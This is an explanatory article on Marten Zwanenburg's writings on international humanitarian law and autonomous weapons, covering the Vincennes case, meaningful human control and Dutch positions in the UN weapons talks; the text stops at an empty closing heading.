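# Marten Zwanenburg on international humanitarian law and autonomous weapons

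## Who Marten Zwanenburg is and what he has written on autonomous weapons

Marten Zwanenburg is a Dutch professor of military law who spent nearly two decades as a government lawyer. His field is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how armies may fight and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting. A small share of his work deals with autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack individual targets without further human intervention once a human has activated them. *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015), a report that the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) wrote for the Dutch government together with the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), describes one of the few such weapons that exist, the Israeli Harpy. It flies over an area that its operators have set in advance and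 attacks enemy radar installations that match programmed characteristics, so the operators know what kind of target it will hit but not which one.

Zwanenburg was a senior legal adviser at the Ministry of Defence from 2002 to 2013 and legal counsel at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs from 2014 to 2021. In 2019 he became professor of military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Since 2021 he has also held a chair at the University of Amsterdam, where he leads a research group on the law of armed conflict and military operations. The university set up that chair with the collaboration and support of the Ministry of Defence. This is relevant when he writes on Dutch defence policy, but it is not evidence that the ministry directs what he writes.

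### The writings and how to read them

Most of Zwanenburg's publications are about questions of military law other than autonomous weapons. His publication list at the University of Amsterdam includes work on occupation, the military use of schools, the privacy of prisoners of war, open-source intelligence, biometrics (recognising people by traits such as fingerprints and voice) and the Dutch Supreme Court's judgment on F-35 parts. Journalists have asked him about exploding pagers in Lebanon and an American blockade of Venezuela. When the university announced his appointment, it listed his current research topics as military operations in space, biometrics, and human rights law in operations abroad, and did not mention autonomous weapons.

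The texts that bear on autonomous weapons are a workshop paper, a series of yearbook reports, a lecture, a book chapter and a policy brief, spread over twenty years. None is a full-length study of the subject by Zwanenburg alone, and some are much stronger evidence of his opinions than others.

In their 2005 workshop paper, *Humans, Agents and International Humanitarian Law*, Zwanenburg, Hans Boddens Hosang and Niek Wijngaards examined the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They asked what might have changed if the ship had made more use of "agents", meaning software or robots that act with some independence. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on law and electronic agents, a field then largely concerned with questions such as whether software can close a contract. Zwanenburg and Boddens Hosang gave the Ministry of Defence's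 Directorate of Legal Affairs as their address, and Wijngaards worked at a research laboratory of Thales, a defence company.

The paper has no disclaimer separating the lawyers' opinions from the ministry's, but it is an argument, not a statement of policy. The three men write "in our view", call the Vincennes case a "platform for conjecture" and leave several of their own questions open. The paper deals more directly with machines choosing targets than any of the other texts. It is also the oldest, so it shows what Zwanenburg was prepared to argue with two co-authors in 2005, and he might put it differently now.

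Zwanenburg has also reported on the Netherlands for the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, which collects annual reports on court cases, legislation and government statements from correspondents in a number of countries. He worked with Nelleke van Amstel, then a project coordinator at a Geneva centre for the democratic control of armed forces (*YIHL Correspondents' Reports Vol. 16, 2013*). Their report on 2016, *The Netherlands* (Zwanenburg and van Amstel 2017), has seven entries, one of which summarises the government's response of March 2016 to the advice on autonomous weapons from the AIV and CAVV.

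That entry describes what the government agreed to and rejected, and gives no evidence of whether Zwanenburg shared its views. The report is not an official document, although he then worked for one of the two ministries that had asked for the advice. In the first footnote each author states that the report "was written in a personal capacity", and Zwanenburg adds that it does not necessarily represent the views of his ministry or any other part of the government. The entry is still good evidence of what Dutch policy was, because he was well placed to describe it accurately. The 2013 report by van Amstel and Zwanenburg gives his post at Foreign Affairs without any such disclaimer, but that probably means little, since the two reports serve the same purpose.

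His inaugural lecture at Amsterdam, on 14 December 2022, is the only item on the list without a co-author. It was about new military technology, with artificial intelligence, space technology and biometrics as examples. In an interview that the University of Amsterdam (2022) published beforehand, Zwanenburg said that he works mainly on interpreting existing law. The interview is a fair guide to his general approach, but it is too short to establish his position on any particular weapon.

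Van de Put and Zwanenburg (2024) develop that approach further in *The 'Technology War' and International Law*, a chapter on the war in Ukraine. They start from the advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the International Court of Justice stated that IHL applies to all weapons, including future ones. Existing law therefore always applies to a new technology, and the chapter sorts technologies by how well the old rules fit them.

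Some technologies fit the existing rules without trouble. Russia's Kinzhal missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, which may change when a state can claim to be acting in self-defence, but the ordinary rules on choosing targets still govern its use. The existing rules also cover Ukraine's naval drones, which the authors compare to the fire ships that the English sent against the Spanish Armada in 1588. Other technologies have features that the rules do not easily cover, so states have to interpret the rules. They read a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of its purpose, and they take into account how the parties have applied it since. Where interpretation is not enough, states may need to adopt new rules.

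The chapter settles little about autonomous weapons. The authors describe it as an analytical framework and disclaim both in-depth analysis of specific technologies and recommendations to states. They also accept that there can be reasonable arguments for putting one technology in more than one category, and that the majority view among states can shift over time. The naval drones don't settle much either, because someone on shore may be steering a boat that has no crew. The chapter shows how Zwanenburg approaches this kind of question, but it would be a misuse to quote it as his verdict on whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty.

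The most recent text is *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (Kwik, Zwanenburg and colleagues, February 2025), a 32-page policy brief that discusses whether commanders can keep military AI under control through rules of engagement and other military directives. Rules of engagement turn complex laws and policies into simpler instructions on when and how to use force (Asser Institute, *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence*, 2024). The brief came out of a workshop for legal, military and technical experts that the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, held on 6 and 7 November 2024. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the institute, led the discussion.

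Kwik, Zwanenburg, C. Took and J. Aarts signed the brief. It records the conclusions of a group of experts, so no single recommendation can be attributed to Zwanenburg alone, although as a named author he presumably supports the whole. He had worked with the institute on the subject before. The programme for the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), on law, ethics and military AI, lists him as one of nine organisers but not as a speaker. His recent talks have been more about data than about weapons. In November 2025, he spoke at West Point about the legal problems that arise when states share data to train and test military AI.

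### Did he take part in the UN talks?

States negotiate about autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to *Conventional Weapons*, by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 126 countries have joined this treaty, which has separate protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Experts first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014 and met again in April 2015. Since 2017, the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts. Zwanenburg was legal counsel at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs from 2014 to 2021, so he may well have contributed to the Dutch position.

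Zwanenburg's name is missing from two documents where it might have appeared. One is the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019), which covers the March and August 2019 sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts. It names ten people in the Dutch delegation, including diplomats, policy officers from two ministries, and advisers from universities in Delft and Amsterdam. The delegation's senior legal adviser from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs was Selma Blank.

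The other document is the 2015 AIV and CAVV report, on which the government based its policy. Its foreword lists the eight members of the joint committee, a corresponding adviser, the secretaries, the interns, and five civil servants who acted as official contacts, three from Foreign Affairs and two from Defence. It also names four outside experts whom the committee interviewed and two doctoral researchers who sat in on its meetings. Zwanenburg is not among them. Terry Gill, a committee member, later edited a book with him, but Dutch military law is a small field, so this does not suggest that Zwanenburg worked on the report.

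This does not prove that he played no part. The 2019 list covers only one year, and he may have attended sessions in another. Ministry lawyers also advise on speeches and letters to parliament that carry only a minister's name. But neither document supports the claim that Zwanenburg represented the Netherlands in the talks or shaped its official statements there, which are the government's.

### The rules in one example

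IHL applies only during armed conflict, and it applies to both sides, whoever started the war and whether or not they had a right to. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the two Additional Protocols of 1977. Additional Protocol I contains most of the detailed rules on attacks. Some important military powers, including the United States, have not ratified it.

A lawful attack must satisfy what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls three cardinal rules: distinction, proportionality and precaution. The Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the English edition of the Dutch advisory report, lists them in the heading of its chapter on lawful targets. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot next to a village market.

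Distinction means that the commander may direct the attack only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. (The 2005 paper calls this rule "discrimination".) The commander therefore may not attack the market. The depot qualifies as a target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A depot that the enemy emptied and abandoned last month would not qualify.

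States disagree about how broadly this test applies. Zwanenburg and colleagues noted that the United States also counts objects that merely sustain a war effort. Dutch ministers took a narrower view in 2016, when members of parliament asked about bombing oil installations held by the armed group ISIS. According to Zwanenburg and van Amstel, the ministers answered that a refinery is usually not a lawful target just because it earns the group money, but can be if it supplies oil for military equipment.

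Proportionality can rule out the attack even though the depot is a lawful target. The rule forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the blast would probably kill forty shoppers and the depot holds a few crates of rifle ammunition, the attack is unlawful. If the depot supplies an offensive that begins tomorrow, the answer is much harder, and no formula converts lives into military advantage. A court reviewing the decision later has to judge it on the information available to the commander at the time.

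Precautions in attack are practical steps to spare civilians. The commander must do what is feasible to verify that the building is a depot, and must choose a weapon and a time that limit the harm, perhaps a smaller warhead at night when the market is closed. The commander should warn civilians if circumstances permit. If a crowd turns up and the expected harm becomes excessive, the commander must call off the attack.

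Article 36 of Additional Protocol I imposes a further duty, long before any attack on the depot. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, which lawyers call an Article 36 review. If the missile in the example could not be aimed at anything smaller than the whole village, the review should stop the army from buying it.

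In this example, a person considers one depot and one market. Someone who launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will attack, so they must answer the same questions in advance for every radar it might find.

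## How distinction applies when machines inform, decide or fire

In civilian life, people can usually undo a software agent's mistake, for example by returning a book it ordered in error. Zwanenburg and colleagues begin their 2005 paper by observing that nobody can reverse an attack on the wrong target, and that the people who used the agent may face prosecution for a war crime. They then ask how distinction applies when agents take over part of a commander's work.

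The paper divides agents by what they do for the commander. Some provide information by filtering and combining data, so that a commander who has too much of it sees the relevant part in time. The authors compare them to programs that find the lowest price for a product on the internet. Others make decisions, which means that they produce goals, plans and schedules and advise on tactics more or less independently. A third kind carries out actions, which can include firing weapons. In 2005 human operators still controlled armed drones remotely, but the authors expected the next generation to be fully autonomous. One agent can combine several of these roles, and the argument applies whether it has a robot body or exists only on a network.

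### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf. Its crew mistook an approaching aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and shot it down. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people on board died.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks and engages targets in the air, on the surface and under water. Operators can adjust how autonomously it does so. Its designers built it for the open ocean, where they did not seriously expect civilians to appear during a battle. The Gulf, however, was crowded with civilian ships and aircraft.

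The main displays showed contacts and their tracks, but operators had to call up a contact's altitude and speed on separate screens. Those screens did not show how fast the figures were changing, so operators had to calculate that themselves while the ship was manoeuvring and firing at the speedboats.

The system for identifying friend or foe (IFF), which picks up signals that differ between military and civilian aircraft, had a worse flaw. Operators pointed it at a contact by setting a "sensor gate", which did not move with the contact. Unless someone reset the gate by hand, the system kept relaying data from the old position. The airliner was sending a civilian signal, but the operators attributed to it the military signal of a real F-14 on the runway at Bandar Abbas. Zwanenburg and his co-authors call this one of the main causes of the mistake.

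Investigators also found what they called scenario fulfilment. The crew expected an attack, so they interpreted the data to fit one, and they trusted the equipment more than it deserved.

### Agents on board

The authors then ask what would have happened if the ship had made more use of agents. An information agent would have had to leave out some details, because Aegis could track hundreds of contacts and full details on each would have overwhelmed the crew. Showing the IFF signal would have helped with flight 655, if the gate was in the right place. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, a civilian signal no longer proves that an airliner is harmless, and its speed and whether it is climbing or descending may matter more. The authors conclude that no single filter fits every situation.

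They say least about agents that advise on decisions, and do not separately examine what one would have done in the incident. Its advice would presumably have depended on its data. It might have told the captain to hold fire if it had received the correct signal, but would have confirmed the crew's error if it had received the signal from the runway.

On agents that fire, the authors concede that Aegis in autonomous mode might not have attacked the airliner, because the system had information that the operators missed. This is a large concession, since it means that more autonomy might have saved 290 people in their main example. But they don't explain how the autonomous mode would have dealt with the misplaced sensor gate, so the example doesn't show that it would have spared the airliner.

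Wood (2026), a philosopher of military ethics, is more confident in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Wood writes that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry IFF, so weapons that attack them need not make hard judgments. The crew of the Vincennes had both speed and IFF data and still misidentified the aircraft, partly because they misread good information, which supports Wood's view, and partly because their equipment gave them the wrong signal, which counts against it.

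### Better information leaves less room for error

Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time, so Zwanenburg and colleagues reason that the law will excuse fewer mistakes if agents give a commander more and better information. Wood relies on the same rule, which goes back to a trial of German generals after the Second World War. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while a pilot overhead cannot, so the law requires more of the infantryman.

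The legal reasoning is still sound, but later research has undermined the assumption that agents improve information. *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska's (2026) doctoral thesis at Amsterdam, draws on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners about AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action. She finds that these systems often add uncertainty. Many outputs come with a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the output is to be accurate. Armed forces struggle to interpret these scores, and some are experimenting with setting a threshold in advance so that users reject the system less often.

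This matters because the law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. A score of 90 percent describes a model's output and doesn't measure how much doubt a commander should have about a particular man in a particular street. Klonowska argues that commanders should actively question whether it is reasonable to rely on a system in the situation at hand. On that view, commanders may still have less room for error than before, but the reason would be that trusting the machine can itself be the mistake. Zwanenburg was one of her supervisors, so he knows this work well, but he doesn't necessarily share its conclusions.

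### What the filter leaves out

The 2005 paper also warns that a filter may remove facts that a commander needs in order to comply with IHL. The problem gets worse in coalitions, where one agent may filter information for officers from several countries. Zwanenburg and his co-authors expected most of this technology to be American, and the United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I. A Dutch officer could therefore see only the information selected by a filter designed around another country's obligations.

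This part of the paper has aged best. Klonowska studied the dashboards of Task Force 59, an American unit, which are meant to combine many streams of data in a "single pane of glass". She concludes that the dashboards influence what users notice and act on, and that they run on the systems of many private companies. Woodcock (2026), in *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, another Amsterdam thesis, makes the related point that practitioners may keep the final decision while the system shapes the options they choose from.

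How much people defer to such systems is less clear. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said that AI strongly influences operators and that it is very difficult to get them to step in exactly when it fails. But *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, members of the public trusted highly trained people more than highly trained AI. In another, national security experts were less willing to start military action when an AI had done the intelligence analysis. The Vincennes crew trusted their equipment too much and also ignored some of the information it could have provided.

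### Categories that depend on circumstances

Zwanenburg and colleagues leave open whether machines will be able to tell civilian from military targets, partly because people find it hard too. States disagree about what counts as a military objective and about when civilians take a "direct part in hostilities", and so lose their protection for as long as they do. The paper gives the example of a civilian technician who maintains the computers that run a commander's communications agent. The enemy may attack the technician on a broad reading of "direct part" but not on a narrow one, and a programmer can't decide which reading is right if lawyers haven't.

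Wood thinks critics make the task sound harder than it is. In a war between regular armies, distinction often means recognising a tank or a uniform. Soldiers who surrender must show it clearly, for example by raising their hands, so a machine only has to recognise the gesture, not infer their intent. Where fighters wear no uniform, the machine can hold fire until someone uses a weapon. Wood accepts that this misses lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone, and suggests that a cautious system would treat them as civilians.

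That is a good answer for people, including the technician, as long as armed forces accept a weapon that passes up many lawful targets. It works less well for objects. A tank is a military objective wherever it stands, but whether a telephone exchange is one depends on who is using it that day, which a camera can't see.

Wood's more basic objection is that distinction regulates attacks, not weapons. A grenade cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either, and the law puts the duty on the person who throws it. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may be lawful in a desert and unlawful near a building site. This is a strong reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature, but the 2005 paper doesn't make that claim. It questions whether anyone can write the criteria in advance. Limiting where and when commanders use the weapon, as Wood suggests,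 reduces that problem but doesn't solve it. In the Gulf in 1988, a commander who followed Wood's advice might have had to keep the autonomous mode switched off.

### Counting lives

To test proportionality, Zwanenburg and his co-authors ask whether Aegis in autonomous mode would have shot down the aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001. A system that holds fire whenever it receives a civilian signal would have spared Iran Air flight 655, but it would also have let the hijacked aircraft through.

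If the system did recognise the hijacking, it would have to weigh the passengers against the people on the ground and possibly a military objective, such as the Pentagon. The authors say it would first have to establish that the airliner had become a military objective, and then compare the expected civilian deaths with the military advantage, rather than just compare numbers of people. That comparison is awkward even for a lawyer, since saving office workers is not obviously a military advantage. The example is weakened by doubt about whether an armed conflict existed that morning, but a hijacking could also happen during a war.

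Wood gives an example that seems to support the opposite conclusion. An enemy command centre in a city, next to an office building, has five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably but weapons less reliably. The drone will kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Wood argues that the attacker is legally obliged to use the drone, since it achieves the same result with fewer civilian deaths.

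Counting works here because the military advantage is roughly the same either way. However, Wood first has to assume that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. According to the 2005 paper, a machine can't derive that judgement from numbers, and in Wood's example a person makes it before the drone takes off.

Another, less comfortable difference is that the bomb kills a secretary because she is close to a target, while the drone kills her because it misidentifies her as one. Wood replies that in both cases the attacker is aiming at the command centre, and that the drone cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense because it only executes a process. This position is consistent, but it leaves little of the duty to verify targets once the drone is inside the building.

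The paper's premise is still right about the law, although military practice may be drifting away from it. Woodcock argues that machine learning brings numbers into qualitative legal standards. Dorsey (2025) traces such "quantification logics" in targeting back to the Vietnam War, so AI did not start them. According to Klonowska, AI analysis of an attack's indirect consequences can broaden what a proportionality assessment considers, but statistical errors also lead to misidentified targets and more civilian casualties.

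### From the crew to the designers

Zwanenburg and colleagues conclude that more autonomy on the Vincennes would only have moved the dilemmas from the captain and crew to the engineers who designed the system. They accept that nobody can run a modern warship without extensive automation, but argue that decisions to attack depend so much on the case and its surroundings that they "may defy resolution" by agents working from criteria fixed in advance.

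Wood would object that responsibility stays with whoever deploys the weapon, and legally this is largely right. IHL binds states and the people who fight for them, but does not directly bind companies. The Dutch government has likewise denied that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. The 2005 paper mentions that the Statute of the International Criminal Court can cover someone who facilitates a war crime by providing the means for it, but doesn't return to this when it discusses designers. Its conclusion makes more sense as a claim about who makes the difficult choices than about who is legally responsible for them.

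Recent work largely agrees with the paper about who makes the choices. Klonowska finds that attempts to build the legal idea of "reasonableness" into AI reflect the developers' own choices about data and models rather than produce objective answers. This gives authority to the people who design the system, who may know little about how armed forces will use it. In the University of Amsterdam interview, she pointed to the dispute between the company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's AI in targeting, in which it emerged that AI companies were unclear about how armed forces would use their systems.

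The picture of designers who write the rules, hand over the system and do no further work on it is out of date. AI systems learn from data that may not match the battlefield, so engineers keep retraining and adjusting them, sometimes at the front, which Klonowska calls "tinkering". A small change in the code can have large effects, and she says that armed forces usually cannot test an updated system adequately. Continued adjustment means that the criteria are no longer fixed in advance, which removes one of the paper's objections, but a commander may now be using a system that behaves differently from the one he or she trained on.

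### Is obeying the law enough?

Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that machines can follow IHL as well as soldiers or better, but still object to autonomous weapons. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described not shooting an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, though he could legally have done so. A machine programmed to attack all lawful targets would have fired, and no one could have hoped for a different outcome.

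The 2005 paper never discusses this. It cites the view of Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, that there are advantages to having human "eyes on target", but the purpose there is to catch the machine's mistakes, not to show mercy.

The argument does nothing for the passengers of flight 655, who were not lawful targets. The captain was free not to fire, but that didn't save them. The argument also seems weaker for a weapon that attacks radar installations than for one that hunts soldiers. The authors accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it, and that a machine programmed for restraint would weaken it, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. It is still a good reason to make states justify such weapons, but not a strong enough one to declare all of them illegal.

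Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend the argument to decision-support systems, because a soldier who follows a recommendation could still formally refuse. Klonowska's findings suggest that the formal power to refuse may matter little when the system has already determined what the soldier sees.

### Military software and AI in Ukraine

Distinction also requires fighters to make themselves recognisable, at least by carrying their weapons openly. Software cannot do that, so Zwanenburg and colleagues take up Schmitt's suggestion to run military agents only on computers with designated military internet addresses. Agents that move between computers would need further restrictions to keep them on those computers. Even then, a civilian agent that supplies information to a military one might become a target.

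The rules on military objectives protect civilian "objects", but the 2024 chapter by van de Put and Zwanenburg shows that states still disagree on the more basic question of whether data is an object. Denmark and Israel say it is not, while Germany and Norway say at least some data is. In January 2023 someone used a program called CaddyWiper to delete data from the systems of Ukrinform, a Ukrainian news agency. The operation arguably violated distinction if the data was an object, but otherwise labelling data as civilian would give it little protection under this rule.

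The same chapter uses AI, and weapons that contain it, as an example of technology that may need new rules. It places a technology in that category whenever states or others call for new rules, whatever the technology's characteristics, so including AI is not a firm judgment that it needs them. The chapter's one concrete case of AI in Ukraine is a company that adapted its commercial transcription and translation service to process intercepted Russian communications and highlight information about Ukrainian forces. In the terms of the 2005 paper, this service is an agent that provides information. The chapter doesn't discuss whether a machine could apply distinction or proportionality by itself.

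The paper focuses more on how the war affects the prospects for regulation. Success on the battlefield gives states a reason to resist limits, which may partly explain why Russia has appeared to frustrate the talks under the CCW. But the use of AI in a real war shows that the risks are already here, which weakens the argument that states need more time to study them. Waiting also makes regulation harder, since states that have invested in a weapon are less willing to restrict it. The paper draws a parallel with thermobaric weapons, which Russia has also used in Ukraine. Some civil society groups want to ban them, but states have shown little interest, perhaps because the weapons are so effective against troops under cover.

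## Meaningful human control and the Dutch position in the UN talks

Dutch policy on autonomous weapons depends on the idea of "meaningful human control". The government adopted it from the 2015 report by the AIV and CAVV, where it means that people make informed, conscious choices about the use of a weapon. Someone who approves every target a computer suggests, without knowing enough about the targets to judge whether an attack is lawful, does not have meaningful human control because their choices are not informed.

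### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation often describe control by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A pilot who drops a guided bomb is in the loop, because the pilot picks the target and the bomb only steers towards it. The operator of a Goalkeeper, a rapid-firing naval gun that automatically tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, is on the loop, because the operator can stop it. The gun fires automatically because a missile flying just above the waves leaves the crew only seconds to react. People are out of the loop once they have launched a Harpy, because nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

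These labels describe only the last moments of an attack. In the 2016 edition of *The Netherlands*, Zwanenburg and van Amstel explain that the Dutch government also considers the "wider loop", in which people formulate objectives, select targets, choose weapons and plan the operation. Before anyone launches a Harpy, for example, staff officers might decide to disable the enemy's air defences, identify the radars those defences use, and choose an area and time in which the weapon is unlikely to encounter anything else. In the Dutch view, these officers can have meaningful control over the attack even though they will not see it happen.

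The government's working definition of an autonomous weapon fits this approach. Under this definition, people set the target criteria beforehand, and whoever decides to use the weapon knows that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The last condition makes the definition narrower than most. Read literally, the definition excludes the Goalkeeper, because the operator can switch the weapon off.

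### Is planning close enough to the strike?

The main objection to the wider loop is that planning is too remote from the strike to count as control. A planner approves a type of target in an area, perhaps hours ahead, and cannot control what the weapon finds there. If this counts as control, almost any weapon is under human control, because people always plan some part of its use.

One reply is that armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back, such as artillery shells. This is true, but a gunner usually knows what the shell is meant to hit, and it lands within a minute or so. A better reply is that having a person make the final decision may help less than people expect. The crew of the Vincennes made the decision to fire on flight 655, and better planning for heavy civilian air traffic in the Gulf might have done more to protect the passengers.

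The 2019 edition of *The Netherlands* also summarises what the foreign minister told parliament that October about what the planning must include. The minister wrote that control is more than a "kill-switch" for turning a system on or off. People must always set the conditions for when and where a weapon operates and which targets it may attack. The weapon can have some autonomy within those boundaries, but a system that can change them by itself is not under meaningful human control and is therefore illegal. How much control people need at each step depends on the system, its targets and the surroundings, and can include supervision during the attack.

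This answers the charge that any planning is enough, but it doesn't settle how old a plan can be. A Dutch court case about an ordinary air strike is more helpful on that question than the policy documents. Kwik and Zwanenburg summarise it in the 2022 edition of *The Netherlands*. In June 2007, Dutch forces defending the Chora district of Afghanistan against the Taliban bombed a walled residential complex where the claimants' families were. In November 2022, the District Court of The Hague held that the attack had violated the principle of distinction. Opposing forces had fired from near the complex about 20 and 15 hours before the bombing, which the court considered too long ago to justify it. The court also emphasised that the duty to verify a target continues up to the moment of the attack.

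People made all the decisions at Chora, and the court did not discuss autonomous weapons. But a weapon that circles for many hours, looking for buildings on a list drawn up the day before, would have the same problem. The Harpy partly avoids it, because a transmitting radar gives the weapon fresh evidence that the radar is there and working, though not about whether a family has just parked beside it. The wider loop is a convincing form of control for short missions against military equipment in places where planners have good reason to expect no civilians. It is much less convincing for buildings and people, whose status can change between the plan and the strike.

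### Who answers for a mistake?

Some critics argue that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap", in which nobody is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. This is because the commander didn't choose the victims, the programmer didn't order the attack, and a court can't punish a machine.

The Dutch government agreed in 2016 with the AIV and CAVV that there is no accountability gap if the weapon is under meaningful human control. According to Zwanenburg and van Amstel's summary, commanders, subordinates and politicians remain accountable for their decisions, and the state's responsibility doesn't change.

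This argument depends on the condition that people have made informed, conscious choices about a weapon. If they have, someone can be held accountable for those choices. The difficult case is a commander who seems to have been in control but could not have foreseen what the weapon did. Often there will be no crime to punish, although that is also true of honest mistakes with ordinary weapons.

The Chora judgment shows that a state can still be liable. The court awarded compensation to the victims without finding that anyone had committed a war crime. It also required the state to explain why it took the complex for a military objective. The government's lawyers suggested that there had probably been intelligence about Taliban commanders inside, and pointed out that the forces had not recorded all their communications and intelligence. The court found this explanation too vague.

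A government that had used an autonomous weapon might find it harder to give such an explanation. It would have to show what the weapon detected and why that matched the criteria, and the evidence might be gone if the weapon destroyed itself in the attack. So the Dutch government is probably right that the law can hold someone responsible, but victims may still struggle to prove their case unless the weapon system keeps good records.

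### From existing law to a ban

Zwanenburg co-wrote the yearbook's Dutch reports on 2013, 2016 and 2022. Together with the 2019 report, they show that the government changed its position on whether autonomous weapons need new law.

The 2013 edition of *The Netherlands* has an entry on "lethal autonomous robots", the term then in use. In a letter to parliament on 26 November 2013, the defence minister wrote that existing law fully applies to all autonomous weapon systems. The government had taken a similar position on armed drones two months earlier, when it agreed with the CAVV that the law doesn't prohibit them as such and said that they are no different from any other weapon system. Few lawyers would dispute that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but it is harder to say whether that law is sufficient.

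By 2016 the Dutch government accepted that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control do not automatically fall into a category prohibited by IHL. It wanted developers to consider the relationship between human and machine from the start. It rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons without such control, because a state could not ensure they complied with the law.

In answers given in 2019, the foreign minister described a fully autonomous weapon as one that carries out the whole targeting process by itself, from formulating the military objective to deciding the time and place of the attack. A Harpy falls far short of this, since people decide all of that except the exact target and moment. The minister reasoned that people cannot have meaningful control over a fully autonomous weapon, that it would therefore already violate international law, and that a new prohibition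 would have no added value.

This was a weak argument against a treaty. Other states may not accept that existing law prohibits these weapons, and a treaty would bind any that joined, whatever their earlier view. The Dutch also defined the weapons so narrowly that rejecting them limited the armed forces very little, since probably no general wants a weapon that sets its own military objectives.

The AIV and CAVV reported again on 3 December 2021 and advised the government to work actively towards a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They also set out options for regulating fully and partly autonomous weapons in more detail, including a new protocol to the CCW. The government accepted the advice on 17 June 2022 and said it would seek the ban and more concrete rules for partly autonomous weapons, possibly in such a protocol. In 2023 the Netherlands also supported a binding instrument.

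Kwik and Zwanenburg's entry on the 2022 response is mostly about the government's reservations. In the government's view, a ban must not cover existing systems that matter to national security, such as the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, but a ban with too narrow a definition may have no effect in practice. The government also thought it important that states helping to develop autonomous weapons join a ban, and it wanted the Ministry of Defence to be free to research weapons that opponents might use, together with allies.

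The concern about the Goalkeeper makes sense even though the government's own 2016 definition excludes it. The Netherlands would not be writing the treaty alone, and many states use broader definitions that apply whether or not someone can stop the attack. The reservation about research is more troubling because any state could use it to justify continuing to develop a banned weapon. A treaty would therefore have to define where research ends and development begins.

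The Dutch government's view of what the law already prohibits changed less than its view of whether a treaty would help. In 2022 it said the main aim of a ban was to preserve human judgment in the use of weapons, which is close to what it had wanted since 2016.

Neither the entries nor the interview before his inaugural lecture in December 2022 includes Zwanenburg's own opinion of this change. In the interview, he named non-binding guidelines as an option alongside interpretation and new treaties, and said that agreement is difficult in each case. His focus on interpretation is a choice of research subject, not evidence that he opposes or supports a treaty on autonomous weapons.

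### The Dutch chairmanship

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, so the Netherlands had to seek agreement among other states.

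He worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This seems broad enough to include a Goalkeeper in automatic mode, so the Dutch concern of 2022 was reasonable. The wording was also agreed only provisionally, because no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did.

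Delegates spent part of the September 2025 session debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). They did not build the text around the Dutch phrase "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" is close to the Dutch view that the necessary degree of control depends on the system and the situation, but it gives states more room to decide for themselves that a little control is appropriate.

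The rolling text is poor evidence of Dutch policy because a chair has to find wording that everyone can accept. A better source is the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. In it, the government acknowledges the "military necessity" of autonomous capabilities, insists that their use must be grounded in IHL, and calls for clear measures "where the current legal framework does not suffice". In 2019 the government saw no added value in new binding rules.

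Support for turning the text into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation counted over 70 such states by 4 September 2026.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

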